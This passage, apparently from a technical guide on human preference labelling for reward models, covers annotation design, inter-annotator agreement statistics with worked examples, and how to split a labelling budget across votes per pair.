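In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) report that annotators preferred the first of two language-model responses 43% of the time and the second 37%. They could rule out a side bias because the annotators had also scored every response on its own, and the first responses had scored higher there too. Most developers won't have separate scores, but they can check for side bias without them by randomizing which clip appears on the left. With 1,000 answers that pick a side, an unbiased group should then choose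 the left clip between about 47% and 53% of the time.

The software should randomly choose which trajectory appears on the left, separately for each annotator. If annotators have no basis for choosing between two trajectories and all click on the left, they will agree perfectly when they see the same arrangement, but only half the time on average when the sides are randomized, as expected from guessing.

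Annotators also shouldn't know which agent produced which clip, because someone who expects the newer version to be better may look for reasons to choose it. *RoboArena* (2025), a project that compares robots across many institutions, uses double-blind comparisons for its rankings, and *WorldMark* (2026), a benchmark of video-generating models, labels its two videos only "Model 1" and "Model 2". File names, training dates and predicted rewards can all reveal which agent produced a clip. Annotators can still learn how the current agent behaves, as Dandekar and colleagues advise, by watching general footage of it first, provided that nobody tells them which clip in a pair comes from the new version.

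### Calibrate before the real labelling

In a calibration session, annotators judge practice pairs and discuss the instructions. The best before-and-after figures come from *RoboJudge* (2026). Its annotators scored robot videos one at a time from 1 to 5 and received feedback over four rounds of 100 practice videos. Exact agreement rose from 32.8% to 52.9%, and agreement within one point rose from 76.2% to 92.1%.

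Higher agreement isn't always an improvement, though. Annotators who get feedback on their answers may learn to imitate the reviewer. That's fine if the question is whether a robot followed an instruction, but if the developer wants to know what different people regard as a natural walk, imitation removes the differences being measured. Dsouza and Kovatchev kept their instructions generic to allow for personal interpretations. A compromise is to define the terms and answer options for annotators without correcting their verdicts on individual pairs.

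The developer should exclude practice answers from the agreement figures and stop changing the instructions once practice ends. *RoboGaze* (2026), which also evaluates generated robot videos, froze its rubric after a four-hour training session and a practice run of 30 clips. Two annotators then judged each clip from scratch. In *RoboJudge*, a second annotator instead reviewed the first one's finished work. That may catch errors, but it measures disagreement poorly because people tend to accept an answer that is already on the screen.

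*RobotArena ∞* (2025) also required a written reason for every comparison and found that this made annotations more accurate. Writing takes time, so a developer on a small budget could ask for reasons only on the overlap set, where they help explain why annotators disagreed.

### Give ties and cannot-tell answers separate codes

*AlignDiff* let workers answer "left", "equal" or "right", and its instructions for height told them to choose "equal" if it was difficult to tell which robot was higher. A stored "equal" could therefore mean that the robots were the same height or that the worker couldn't tell, and no later analysis can separate the two. Separate buttons for these cases, like those Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors, would have recorded the difference.

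The instructions should also specify how small a difference counts as a tie. PPaint's experts could answer "tie", and their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Experts with higher rates agreed less with the group's consensus, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. Another explanation is that an expert who often answers "tie" provides fewer decisive comparisons for building a ranking, so the ranking will be noisier even if the expert judges quality just as well.

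*WorldMark* found a similar pattern across questions rather than annotators. On questions with more ties, the preferences annotators did express matched the benchmark's automatic scores less often (a correlation of −0.76 across ten questions). Ties in that study probably mark questions that are hard to judge. If one annotator's tie rate is far above the others' during calibration, the developer should first ask what that person means by a tie.

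### Store every vote

Each judgment should have its own row, with the pair, the annotator, the answer, which clip was on the left, the time taken and the version of the instructions. Keeping only totals limits which measures of agreement can be calculated later. *VABench* (2026) had three annotators judge trajectories on nine criteria but kept only the tally for each run. It could still report how often all three agreed, but it couldn't calculate agreement between particular annotators or find out whether one was stricter than the rest. *WorldMark* kept each annotator's totals but not the answers to individual pairs, so it couldn't calculate Fleiss' kappa, a standard agreement measure for several annotators.

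Replays are also worth recording. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of people comparing language-model responses, annotators who agreed were more likely to have re-read the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses. If the same is true of video, repeated switching between clips would be an easily collected sign that a pair is close.

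### Test a remedy at equal cost

Later sections discuss remedies such as collecting more votes per pair or comparing by ranked criteria. To find out whether a remedy works, a developer has to train reward models with and without it, using the same amount of annotators' time for each, and compare them on the same test pairs.

Each test pair needs many votes, perhaps ten, and none of the clips should come from runs used in training. Annotators should answer the same question for every test pair, whichever labelling schemes are being tested. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people judge the same 720 pairs of responses in two formats, scoring each response and choosing between the two. The pairs with large disagreements in one format were mostly different from those in the other. If the developer used each scheme to collect its own test labels, they would be comparing results on two different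 sets of hard pairs.

The developer should report results separately for unanimous and split pairs. Suppose half the test pairs are unanimous. One reward model gets 95% of these right and 55% of the split pairs, while another gets 85% and 65%. Both average 75%, but the second makes three times as many mistakes on unanimous pairs. For split pairs, comparing the model's predicted probability with the vote share is better than measuring accuracy, since even a perfect model can match only 60% of the votes on a pair that split six to four.

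In PPaint, fifteen experts judged 150 paintings both by comparing pairs and by rating single paintings from 1 to 5. All five experts on a panel agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% when the researchers converted their ratings into comparisons. Part of this gap may come from the conversion, because a five-point scale gives many paintings the same score. The experts had also seen every painting before they began the comparisons.

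But the comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7. One expert's comparisons took roughly seven hours and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's. Three experts' ratings took under an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's ratings. Each method was checked against the full panel's results from that same method, so these figures don't prove that ratings are better, and fewer comparisons might have done nearly as well. Still, the advantage that comparisons have per expert may disappear when measured per hour. Dsouza and Kovatchev found little advantage even without counting time. Two annotators gave the same preference on 59% of pairs when they compared responses, and on 54% when the researchers inferred preferences from their scores.

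Finally, the developer should train an agent on each reward model and test how it behaves. A reward model can predict votes well on recorded clips and still give high rewards to behaviour that none of the clips contained. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) compares robot training methods, not labelling schemes, but its test would work here. The researchers grouped trials into 28 blocks, each with one instruction and one arrangement of objects, and ran each of five trained robot policies (the rules by which an agent chooses actions) three times per block. The operator saw only anonymous labels for the policies. To compare two policies, the researchers counted how many blocks each won. If no blocks were tied, a policy would have to win at least 20 of the 28 for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

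### Dividing 2,000 judgments

Suppose a developer has ten annotators and can afford 200 judgments from each. One reasonable division is:

| Use | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Overlap | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Repeats | 200 | 1 extra, from the same annotator | 200 |
| Test | 60 | 10 | 600 |

Each annotator judges 90 training pairs, 30 overlap pairs and all 60 test pairs, and judges 20 of the training or overlap pairs a second time. The overlap pairs also go into training, so the reward model learns from 1,000 different pairs. That is more than the 700 comparisons per task that Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots, though harder tasks may need many more. In a round of 20,000 judgments, the same repeats and test pairs would make up only 4%.

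If annotators agree with each other about 80% of the time, the overlap set measures this to within about 6 percentage points. The repeats are about as precise when pooled across all annotators. For a single annotator, 20 repeats leave a margin of about 18 points either way, which is too wide to justify dismissing anyone.

To test whether three votes per pair work better than one, the developer can split the 900 training judgments in half and train one reward model on 450 pairs with one vote each and another on 150 pairs with three votes each. The developer should draw both sets at random from the same pool and exclude the overlap votes. If a remedy takes longer per judgment, the developer should instead give each method equal annotation time. For example, if a plain choice takes 20 seconds and a comparison by ranked criteria takes 30, then 450 plain choices take the same time as 300 ranked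 ones.

A test set of 60 pairs can detect only large effects. If 36 of them are unanimous and a reward model gets 90% of those right, the margin of error is about 10 points. The developer could spend the same 600 judgments on 120 pairs with five votes each, which would measure accuracy more precisely but make it harder to tell unanimous pairs from split ones. A pair on which 10% of people dissent has a 35% chance of looking unanimous with ten votes and a 59% chance with five. The trials of the trained agents are in addition to the 2,000 judgments and, on real robots, may well cost more than the labelling.

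## Calculating agreement and reading the result

Before calculating how often annotators agree on the overlap pairs, the developer needs to convert every answer from a screen position to a trajectory. If the software randomises the sides separately for each annotator, two annotators will click on the same side about half the time, however often they prefer the same trajectory.

Suppose annotators A and B judge the same 100 pairs and can answer "first", "tie" or "second":

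| | B: first | B: tie | B: second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: first | 30 | 5 | 8 | 43 |
| A: tie | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| A: second | 7 | 5 | 30 | 42 |
| Total | 42 | 15 | 43 | 100 |

The two annotators chose the same clip in 60 pairs and both answered "tie" in 5. They chose different clips in 15, and in the remaining 20 one answered "tie" while the other chose a clip.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

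Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the two answers match. Here it is 65 out of 100, or 0.65. It's easy to understand, but it depends on how many answers the interface offers. Two people answering at random would agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when the same two annotators judge every pair. Let $P_o$ be the raw agreement, and let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the shares of A's and B's answers that fall on option $k$. Then

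$$P_e = \sum_k a_k b_k, \qquad \kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

$P_e$ is the agreement we would expect if A and B kept their answer frequencies but answered without regard to the clips. In the example it is $0.43 \times 0.42 + 0.42 \times 0.43 + 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.38$. That leaves 0.62 of possible agreement beyond chance, of which A and B achieved 0.27, so kappa is 0.43. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

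With two answers, each used half the time, $P_e$ is 0.5 and the formula becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 0.5}{0.5} = 2P_o - 1.$$

If the developer randomises which trajectory counts as "first" and allows no ties, the answers will be roughly balanced and this shortcut will be close. An agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of 0.60, and 65% gives 0.30. A and B reached 0.43 with the same 65% because they had a third option, which made chance agreement less likely. So raw agreement from a forced choice isn't comparable with that from an interface with a tie button.

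### The treatment of ties changes the answer

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. But an annotator who answers "tie" is closer to one who answers "first" than an annotator who answers "second" is. Weighted kappa allows for this by giving each combination of answers a penalty $w_{ij}$. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of pairs on which A gave answer $i$ and B gave answer $j$, then

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, a_i b_j}.$$

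Matching answers have a penalty of 0, and opposite choices have a penalty of 1. A tie against a choice has a penalty of 1/2 under linear weights and 1/4 under quadratic weights. With linear weights, A and B have an average penalty of $0.15 + 0.20/2 = 0.25$, against 0.49 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.49. With quadratic weights, the average penalty is 0.20, against 0.43 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.53.

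A developer could also drop every pair on which anyone answered "tie". That leaves 75 pairs, of which A and B agree on 60.

| Treatment of ties | Pairs used | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Third answer, all disagreements equal | 100 | 0.43 |
| Linear weights | 100 | 0.49 |
| Quadratic weights | 100 | 0.53 |
| Drop every pair with a tie | 75 | 0.60 |

The annotators' answers are the same in every row, so anyone who publishes a kappa for comparisons has to say how they treated ties and how many pairs they dropped. Weighting doesn't always raise kappa. If all 35 disagreements had been opposite choices, unweighted kappa would have been 0.36 and linear-weighted kappa 0.30.

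The best version depends on how the developer will train. If training discards ties, 0.60 describes only the three quarters of pairs that remain. If training stores a tie as $y = 0.5$, halfway between the two choices, a weighted kappa fits better. There is no strong reason to prefer linear or quadratic weights, so the developer should choose before seeing the results. Cannot-tell answers don't belong on this scale, so the developer should treat them as missing and report how often they occurred.

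A separate kappa for each answer can show which answers the annotators disagree about most. OriginLab's *Algorithm for Attribute Agreement Analysis*, the documentation for a statistics program, gives a formula equivalent to sorting the data into "this answer" and "any other answer". In the example, kappa is 0.49 for "first" and for "second" but only 0.22 for "tie". Of the 25 pairs that at least one annotator called a tie, both called only 5 a tie. A and B probably have different ideas of how small a difference counts as a tie, and a clearer instruction might help.

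### Three or more annotators

Cohen's kappa needs the same two people throughout. In a crowd-sourced round, different people usually judge different pairs, so the developer needs Fleiss' kappa. If $m$ annotators judge pair $i$ and $x_{ij}$ of them choose answer $j$, the agreement on that pair is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer:

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j x_{ij}(x_{ij}-1)}{m(m-1)}.$$

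Averaging $P_i$ over all pairs gives $P_o$. Chance agreement is $P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the share of all answers that fall on option $j$. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa. In the example, Fleiss' kappa is also 0.43, because A chooses each of the three answers about as often as B does.

Researchers with three annotators often report only how often all three agreed. When there are two possible answers, the developer can convert this unanimity rate $u$ into pairwise agreement. A unanimous vote contains three agreeing pairs of annotators out of three, while a two-to-one vote contains one out of three. So

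$$P_o = u + \frac{1-u}{3} = \frac{1+2u}{3}.$$

*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan et al., 2026) had the same three annotators compare 200 pairs of robot videos from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The study hid which robot policy had produced each video, randomised which side each video appeared on, and allowed no ties. All three annotators agreed on 78.5% of pairs, which converts to a pairwise agreement of about 0.86 and, with each side chosen equally often, a kappa of about 0.71. On another 200 pairs, from a simulator built to match a real robot, all three agreed on 80.0%, a pairwise agreement of about 0.87.

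Larger panels are unanimous less often, so unanimity rates from studies with different panel sizes need to be converted before they are compared. If five annotators of the same quality had judged the LIBERO videos, and every pair had been equally hard, all five would have agreed on about 67% of the pairs.

Agreement also depends on the mix of pairs. In 67 of the 200 LIBERO pairs, one robot succeeded and the other failed, which should usually be easy to judge. If the annotators always agreed on those 67, their pairwise agreement on the remaining 133 was about 78%. A developer whose robots nearly always succeed should expect agreement closer to 78%.

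If annotators can also choose a tie, the unanimity rate $u$ gives only a range for pairwise agreement, from $u$ to $(1+2u)/3$, because three annotators can give three different answers. Dong and colleagues' annotators, who could answer "equivalent", were unanimous on the speed of Walker in 84% of pairs, so their pairwise agreement was between 84% and 89%.

Fleiss' kappa also needs the same number of answers on every pair. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends Krippendorff's alpha when answers are missing or have a natural order. Its formula uses disagreement instead of agreement:

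$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two answers to the same pair, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two answers taken at random from the whole dataset. In the example, alpha is 0.43 if every disagreement has a distance of 1, and 0.53 with the quadratic penalties from weighted kappa. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, describe Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha as the most flexible measures for unordered answers. The choice between them hardly matters for a complete dataset, but when some answers are missing, alpha keeps every pair that has at least two.

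Because alpha comes in several versions, researchers need to name the one they used. *STRIDE* (Ni, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports 66% pairwise agreement and an alpha of 0.698 for 50 online annotators who answered questions about pedestrian movement in various scenes. If every disagreement has a distance of 1, $D_e$ can't exceed 1, so alpha can't be higher than raw agreement on the same answers. Perhaps the alpha gave partial credit for close answers, or the two figures describe different sets of answers. A separate breakdown in the paper gives an overall agreement of 76.6% and an alpha of 0.702, which is possible, but alpha is again higher than raw agreement in two of its eleven crowd categories.

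### When one answer dominates

Kappa can be low even when annotators rarely disagree. This happened in *VABench* with yes-or-no verdicts on single trajectories. The criteria included whether the robot had located its target and whether it had analysed the fine details before making contact.

| Criterion | All three agreed | Pairwise agreement | Majority said yes | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
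| Located the target | 97.4% | 98% | 97.4% | 0.723 | 0.982 |
| Analysed details before contact | 87.4% | 92% | 32.1% | 0.797 | 0.856 |

The annotators agreed more often about locating the target, but kappa for that criterion is lower. Nearly every answer was yes, so two people answering yes at that rate without watching would have agreed about 94% of the time. The annotators could exceed that rate by at most about 6 percentage points, and they exceeded it by between 4 and 5.

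Gwet's AC1 replaces the chance term with one that shrinks when a single answer dominates. With $q$ possible answers and overall shares $p_k$,

$$P_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k), \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

For locating the target, chance agreement is 6% under AC1 and 94% under kappa, so AC1 is almost as high as raw agreement. In the 100-pair example, AC1 is 0.49 and kappa is 0.43. The two are equal when there are only two possible answers and each annotator uses both equally often.

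AC1 has the opposite weakness. Suppose two annotators each mark 3 of 100 robots as having missed the target, but never the same robot. They haven't agreed on a single failure, yet raw agreement is 94% and AC1 is also 0.94, while kappa is −0.03. Kappa is the better warning sign for a developer who wants to find the rare failures, though raw agreement is enough if the developer only wants to know how many labels are in dispute. Raw agreement, kappa and the frequency of each answer are worth reporting together. *VABench* reports all three alongside AC1.

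In pairwise comparisons, randomizing the order within each pair keeps "first" and "second" answers roughly balanced, so this problem usually doesn't arise unless the developer records answers by agent. Suppose two annotators compare a new agent with an old one on 100 pairs. Both prefer the new agent on 85 pairs and the old one on 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each preferring the new agent on 5. If the developer codes the answers as "new" and "old", chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.44. With the same answers coded as "first" and "second", kappa is about 0.80.

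Both figures are correct. The 0.44 measures how well the annotators agree on the exceptions, given that the new agent usually wins. The 0.80 measures how well they agree on the better clip when we don't know which agent produced each clip. The 0.80 is usually more relevant for training a reward model that sees only the clips.

### Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a coefficient specifically for paired comparisons in 1940. They considered a complete design, in which $m$ annotators each judge all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that can be made from $n$ items. If $\Sigma$ is the number of agreements between pairs of annotators, added up over all the pairs of items, then

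$$u = \frac{2\Sigma}{\binom{m}{2}\binom{n}{2}} - 1.$$

(This $u$ is unrelated to the unanimity rate above.) The fraction $\Sigma / \bigl[\binom{m}{2}\binom{n}{2}\bigr]$ is the average pairwise agreement, so the coefficient equals $2P_o - 1$, the same value as kappa with balanced sides. Its maximum is 1, and its minimum, according to R Documentation's *kendall.u*, is $-1/(m-1)$ when the number of annotators $m$ is even and $-1/m$ when it is odd. With three annotators the coefficient can't go below $-1/3$, because at least two of them must agree when there are only two answers.

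The coefficient comes with a chi-square test of whether the annotators agree more than chance would predict. Passing that test is only weak evidence that the labels are reliable. Two annotators who agree on 58% of 1,000 pairs are clearly doing better than chance, but few developers would be happy with their labels.

Ties also cause problems for $u$. Real Statistics' *Kendall’s coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons* includes a worked example in which a judge who sees no difference gives half a point to each side. Scoring A and B's answers this way gives a $u$ of only 0.30. When both answer "tie", each clip gets one point in total, just as it does when they choose opposite clips, so the formula counts a shared tie as complete disagreement.

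### Circular triads

A complete design lets the developer check something that agreement can't measure, which is whether an annotator's choices fit into any order at all. If someone prefers clip X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the three choices form a circular triad. The developer doesn't have to search for these by hand. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) gives the usual formula for their number $c$, where $p_i$ is the number of comparisons that item $i$ wins:

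$$c = \frac{n(n^2-1)}{24} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(p_i - \frac{n-1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The coefficient of consistency, $\zeta$, compares this with the largest possible number. For an even number of items,

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{24c}{n^3-4n},$$

and for an odd number $n$ replaces $4n$ in the denominator.

Suppose A judges all 15 pairs among six clips, and the clips win 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. The formula gives two circular triads out of a possible eight, so $\zeta$ is 0.75. Someone choosing at random would produce five on average, because a quarter of the possible results for any three clips are circular. One clip beat all five others and a second beat the remaining four, so both circular triads are among the bottom four. A may find those four hard to tell apart, or may be switching between criteria. If A judges the same triad again and gets the same circular result, switching criteria is the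 more likely explanation.

*From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), which asked people where labels should go on a map, calculated $\zeta$ separately for each participant to check whether that person could judge reliably. The developer should do the same rather than rely on agreement between annotators. If every annotator prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, they agree perfectly, but $\zeta$ is 0 for each of them and no set of rewards can reproduce their choices.

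*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) recommends $\zeta$ as a check on rankings because it needs no further comparisons and no known correct answer. However, it avoids further comparisons only if someone has already judged every pair in a small group of items, and most trajectory datasets don't contain such groups. If a developer draws 1,000 pairs at random from 2,000 clips, the expected number of triples with all three pairs present is less than one. The developer has to plan the groups in advance, for example by choosing six clips and giving all 15 pairs to each annotator.

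Data can contain few circular triads even when no single set of rewards fits them well. In simulations in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), the standard test based on circular triads often missed a poor fit because it considers only three items at a time. A method that combined information from all the comparisons detected poor fit more often. Ties also complicate the count, because Kendall and Babington Smith assumed there were none. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that ties create five further types of triad. With four items, they raise the maximum number of inconsistent triads from two to four. An annotator who sees no difference between X and Y or between Y and Z, but prefers X to Z, counts as inconsistent, even though we would expect this if each difference is too small to notice alone but the two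 together are noticeable.

Annotators' complete rankings can agree well even when their votes on individual pairs don't. In PPaint, the panels of experts were unanimous on fewer than half the pairs, but Zhao and colleagues found that each expert's ranking had a correlation of between 0.777 and 0.923 with the group's consensus. Each painting appears in many comparisons, so an expert's occasional odd choice has little effect on its final rank. If a trajectory appears in only one pair, there are no other comparisons to offset an odd choice.

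### How precise is the figure?

A kappa from 100 pairs is only an estimate. The overview of radiological studies recommends bootstrapping to get confidence intervals for Fleiss' kappa, using a script from Zapf and colleagues, and the same method works for every coefficient here. The developer draws 100 pairs at random from the original 100, replacing each one after drawing it, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. The developer recalculates kappa, repeats the process about 2,000 times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

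For A and B, this gives an interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.57 around the kappa of 0.43. A developer who rewrites the instructions and gets 0.55 on a new set of 100 pairs can't conclude that the new instructions helped. Halving the width of the interval would take about 400 pairs.

The developer should resample whole pairs, with all their votes, because votes on the same pair are related. If the same trajectory appears in many pairs, those pairs are related too, so it is safer to resample groups of pairs that share trajectories. The interval still applies only to these annotators, however many pairs they judge.

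### From agreement to accuracy

Under some strong assumptions, agreement between annotators also shows how often each of them is right. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, every annotator finds it with the same probability $a$ on every pair, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with two possible answers

$$P_o = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2P_o-1}}{2}.$$

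An agreement of 73% gives an individual accuracy of about 84%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reported a similar level of agreement among its training labellers, 72.6%. For the LIBERO videos, the same formula gives an accuracy of about 92% from 86% agreement.

Individual accuracy also limits the score that a reward model can get on a test set with one label per pair. If the model is right with probability $r$, and its mistakes are independent of the annotators', it matches the label with probability

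$$r a + (1-r)(1-a).$$

If annotators are right 84% of the time, even a perfect model would match only 84% of their labels, and a model that matches 76% of them is right about 88% of the time. Label errors also make models look more alike. With these labels, a true difference of 5 percentage points between two models shrinks to about 3.4 points in the measured results.

The formula overestimates accuracy when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose half the pairs are obvious and everyone gets them right, while annotators guess on the other half. Their average accuracy is 75%. They agree on all of the obvious pairs and half of the others, so their agreement rate is also 75%. For that rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 85%.

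We can still limit the best possible score without assuming that every pair is equally hard. On a pair where a share $p$ of annotators would choose the first clip, two random annotators agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The best prediction matches a random annotator with a probability equal to the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Averaged over all the pairs, that best score always lies between

$$P_o \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2P_o-1}}{2}.$$

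With 73% agreement, the ceiling is therefore between 73% and 84%. If a reward model scores 90% on single labels from the same annotators, the developer should check whether the test pairs were easier than the overlap pairs, or whether test recordings were used in training. The overlap set might also have been too small. An agreement of 73% on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the upper limit of 84% could be anywhere from 77% to 90%.

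The ceiling applies to how often votes match, and annotators can agree on a wrong answer. In the travel-planning run, for example, two annotators who both trust the mistaken budget approval will cast the same wrong vote. A reward model that learns the same mistake will match their labels and look accurate. Shared mistakes raise both agreement and measured accuracy, so neither figure can reveal them. The developer needs an outside check, such as the simulator's true return or an expert's review of the record.

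There is also no single correct answer when annotators want different things. If 60% of people always prefer the faster robot and 40% always prefer the steadier one, two random people agree 52% of the time. The formula converts this to an accuracy of 60%, although nobody made a mistake. The figure still describes how well a single reward model can predict a random person's choice, but better-trained annotators wouldn't raise it.

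The ceiling changes if the test labels come from a majority vote. Wang, Ruan and colleagues tested eight AI models that can watch video, using the majority vote of their three annotators as the reference. On average, the models agreed with the majority on 82.9% of the LIBERO pairs and 91.9% of the pairs from the simulator matched to a real robot. An individual annotator agreed with it about 93% of the time on average in both settings, since all three annotators agree with the majority on a unanimous pair and two of the three do on a split pair. The models were therefore about 10 points behind people on LIBERO but close to them on the other videos. The comparison slightly favours the people, because each annotator's own vote helped to decide the majority.

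### Published figures

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most directly relevant figures for language-model agents that use tools. Two annotators independently chose the better trajectory in each of 291 pairs. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 for complex planning, 0.75 for recovering from errors, 0.81 for cases where the tools were irrelevant or unavailable, and 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests. With balanced answers, these values correspond to raw agreement of 86% to 93%.

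The agreement rates are probably higher than a developer would get on unfiltered pairs. AI judges had already scored the trajectories, and the researchers had discarded cases that were still ambiguous after a second review and kept only pairs for which a separate AI comparison confirmed the result. The differences between categories are also uncertain, because 80 planning pairs and 51 refusal pairs are too few to establish that people agree more about refusals than about plans.

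| Study | What people judged | Published agreement | Approximate pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ruan and colleagues, LIBERO | Pairs of robot videos, no ties | 78.5% unanimous among three | 86% |
| Wang, Ruan and colleagues, matched simulator | Pairs of robot videos, no ties | 80.0% unanimous among three | 87% |
| Dong and colleagues, speed | Pairs of simulated robot clips, ties allowed | 84% unanimous among three | 84–89% |
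| Dong and colleagues, humanness | Pairs of simulated robot clips, ties allowed | 72% unanimous among three | 72–81% |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Pairs of tool-using agents' trajectories, after filtering | Kappa 0.71–0.86 | 86–93% if answers were balanced |
| *VABench* | Yes-or-no criteria on single robot trajectories | 95.7% unanimous among three, kappa 0.94 | 97% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Pairs of language-model responses | 59% | 59% |
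| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 (historical) | Language-model responses | 72.6% | 73% |

The robot and text studies in this table differ in more than their subject, so the table doesn't show that people agree more about robots than about text. The robot studies gave annotators specific criteria, and many of their pairs contained a visible success and a visible failure. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left room for personal interpretation. A developer can use the table to notice a surprising result in their own data, but should compare that result with the study whose pairs and answer options are most similar to theirs.

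Wang, Hu and colleagues describe their kappas as "substantial" to "almost perfect". These words come from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, which calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. Landis and Koch said the divisions were arbitrary, and they can be misleading for trajectory comparisons. In *VABench*, two annotators disagreed about locating the target only about 2% of the time, but the scale would call their agreement merely substantial. In the new-and-old-agent example, coding the same votes differently moves kappa from moderate to the top of the substantial range.

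The scale is also the same whatever the labels are used for. With balanced answers, a kappa of 0.61 means that annotators agree on about 80% of pairs, and under the independence assumptions about one label in nine is wrong. A reward model trained on thousands of pairs may well be usable despite those errors. But the same labels would be a poor test set for choosing between two models that are right 90% and 92% of the time, because the expected difference in their scores would be only about 1.6 points.

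A low kappa does not always mean that the annotators did badly. A developer who wants to learn individual preferences, as Zhang and colleagues did in *RobotEQ 3.0*, could have excellent data and a kappa that counts as slight agreement on the scale.

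## Using several annotators per pair and combining their votes

A developer with 3,000 judgments to spend can collect one vote on each of 3,000 pairs or three votes on each of 1,000. Three votes give cleaner labels. Suppose each annotator is right 84% of the time, which is what the independence formula gives for 73% agreement, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then right with probability

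$$0.84^3 + 3 \times 0.84^2 \times 0.16 = 0.93.$$

The error rate drops from 16% to 7%, but the reward model sees only a third as many pairs.

### One vote on many pairs or several votes on fewer

A rule of thumb makes the two options comparable. If a label for the better clip counts as +1 and a label for the worse clip as −1, labels that are right with probability $a$ average $2a-1$. This average is 1 for perfect labels and 0.68 for labels that are right 84% of the time, so mistakes at that rate reduce the signal to 68% of its full strength. The number of labels needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its strength, so $n$ labels are worth about $n(2a-1)^2$ perfect ones.

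| Votes per pair | Label is right | Pairs from 3,000 judgments | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 3,000 | 1,390 |
| 2, plus a third if they disagree | 93% | 1,320 | 980 |
| 3 | 93% | 1,000 | 740 |
| 5 | 97% | 600 | 530 |

By this measure, single votes are worth nearly twice as much as majorities of three. They are worth more at every level of accuracy, from about 1.3 times as much when annotators are barely better than guessing to 3 times as much when annotators never make mistakes.

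If a developer does want majorities of three, the method in the second row needs the fewest votes, because a third annotator can't change the result once two agree. At 84% accuracy, two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, so a majority of three takes 2.27 votes on average. The overlap set still needs all three votes on every pair.

The table assumes that new pairs are free, which is roughly true in a simulator. Suppose instead that recording a pair costs as much as $c$ judgments. A pair with one vote costs $c+1$ and a pair with three costs $c+3$, so three votes are the better purchase when

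$$\frac{0.744}{c+3} > \frac{0.462}{c+1},$$

or when $c$ is above 2.3. If the developer buys the third vote only after a disagreement, the break-even point falls to 1.1. On a real robot, recording two runs might take an operator five minutes and judging them 20 seconds. Then $c$ is 15, if both people earn the same, and three votes per pair give about 43% more for the money. Language-model agents are often the opposite case. A computer can produce another run cheaply, but a careful reader may need half an hour to judge it, so extra votes are the expensive part.

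Extra votes also make sense when there are no more pairs to label. A developer with 40 recordings of a robot that no longer exists can make only 780 pairs from them, and each recording appears in 39 of those pairs.

Test sets need extra votes because a developer usually wants to know how good a reward model is and which pairs it gets wrong, as well as how it compares with another model. A model that is right 90% of the time will match only 77% of single votes from these annotators, and most of its apparent errors will be the annotators' mistakes. It would match the majority vote of five annotators on 87% of pairs. If the only question is which of two models is better, single votes on more pairs will still settle it sooner.

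The rule tends to overstate the value of single votes, because it assumes that the network pools similar pairs and doesn't memorise wrong labels. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) tested the choice on ordinary classification datasets and found that repeated labelling only sometimes produced better models. It was more attractive when labels were noisy or items were costly to obtain, and it worked best when the extra votes went to the most uncertain items. Nobody seems to have published an equal-cost test of this choice for reward models trained on trajectories, so a developer with a large budget should run a small test first.

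### What a majority vote can and can't correct

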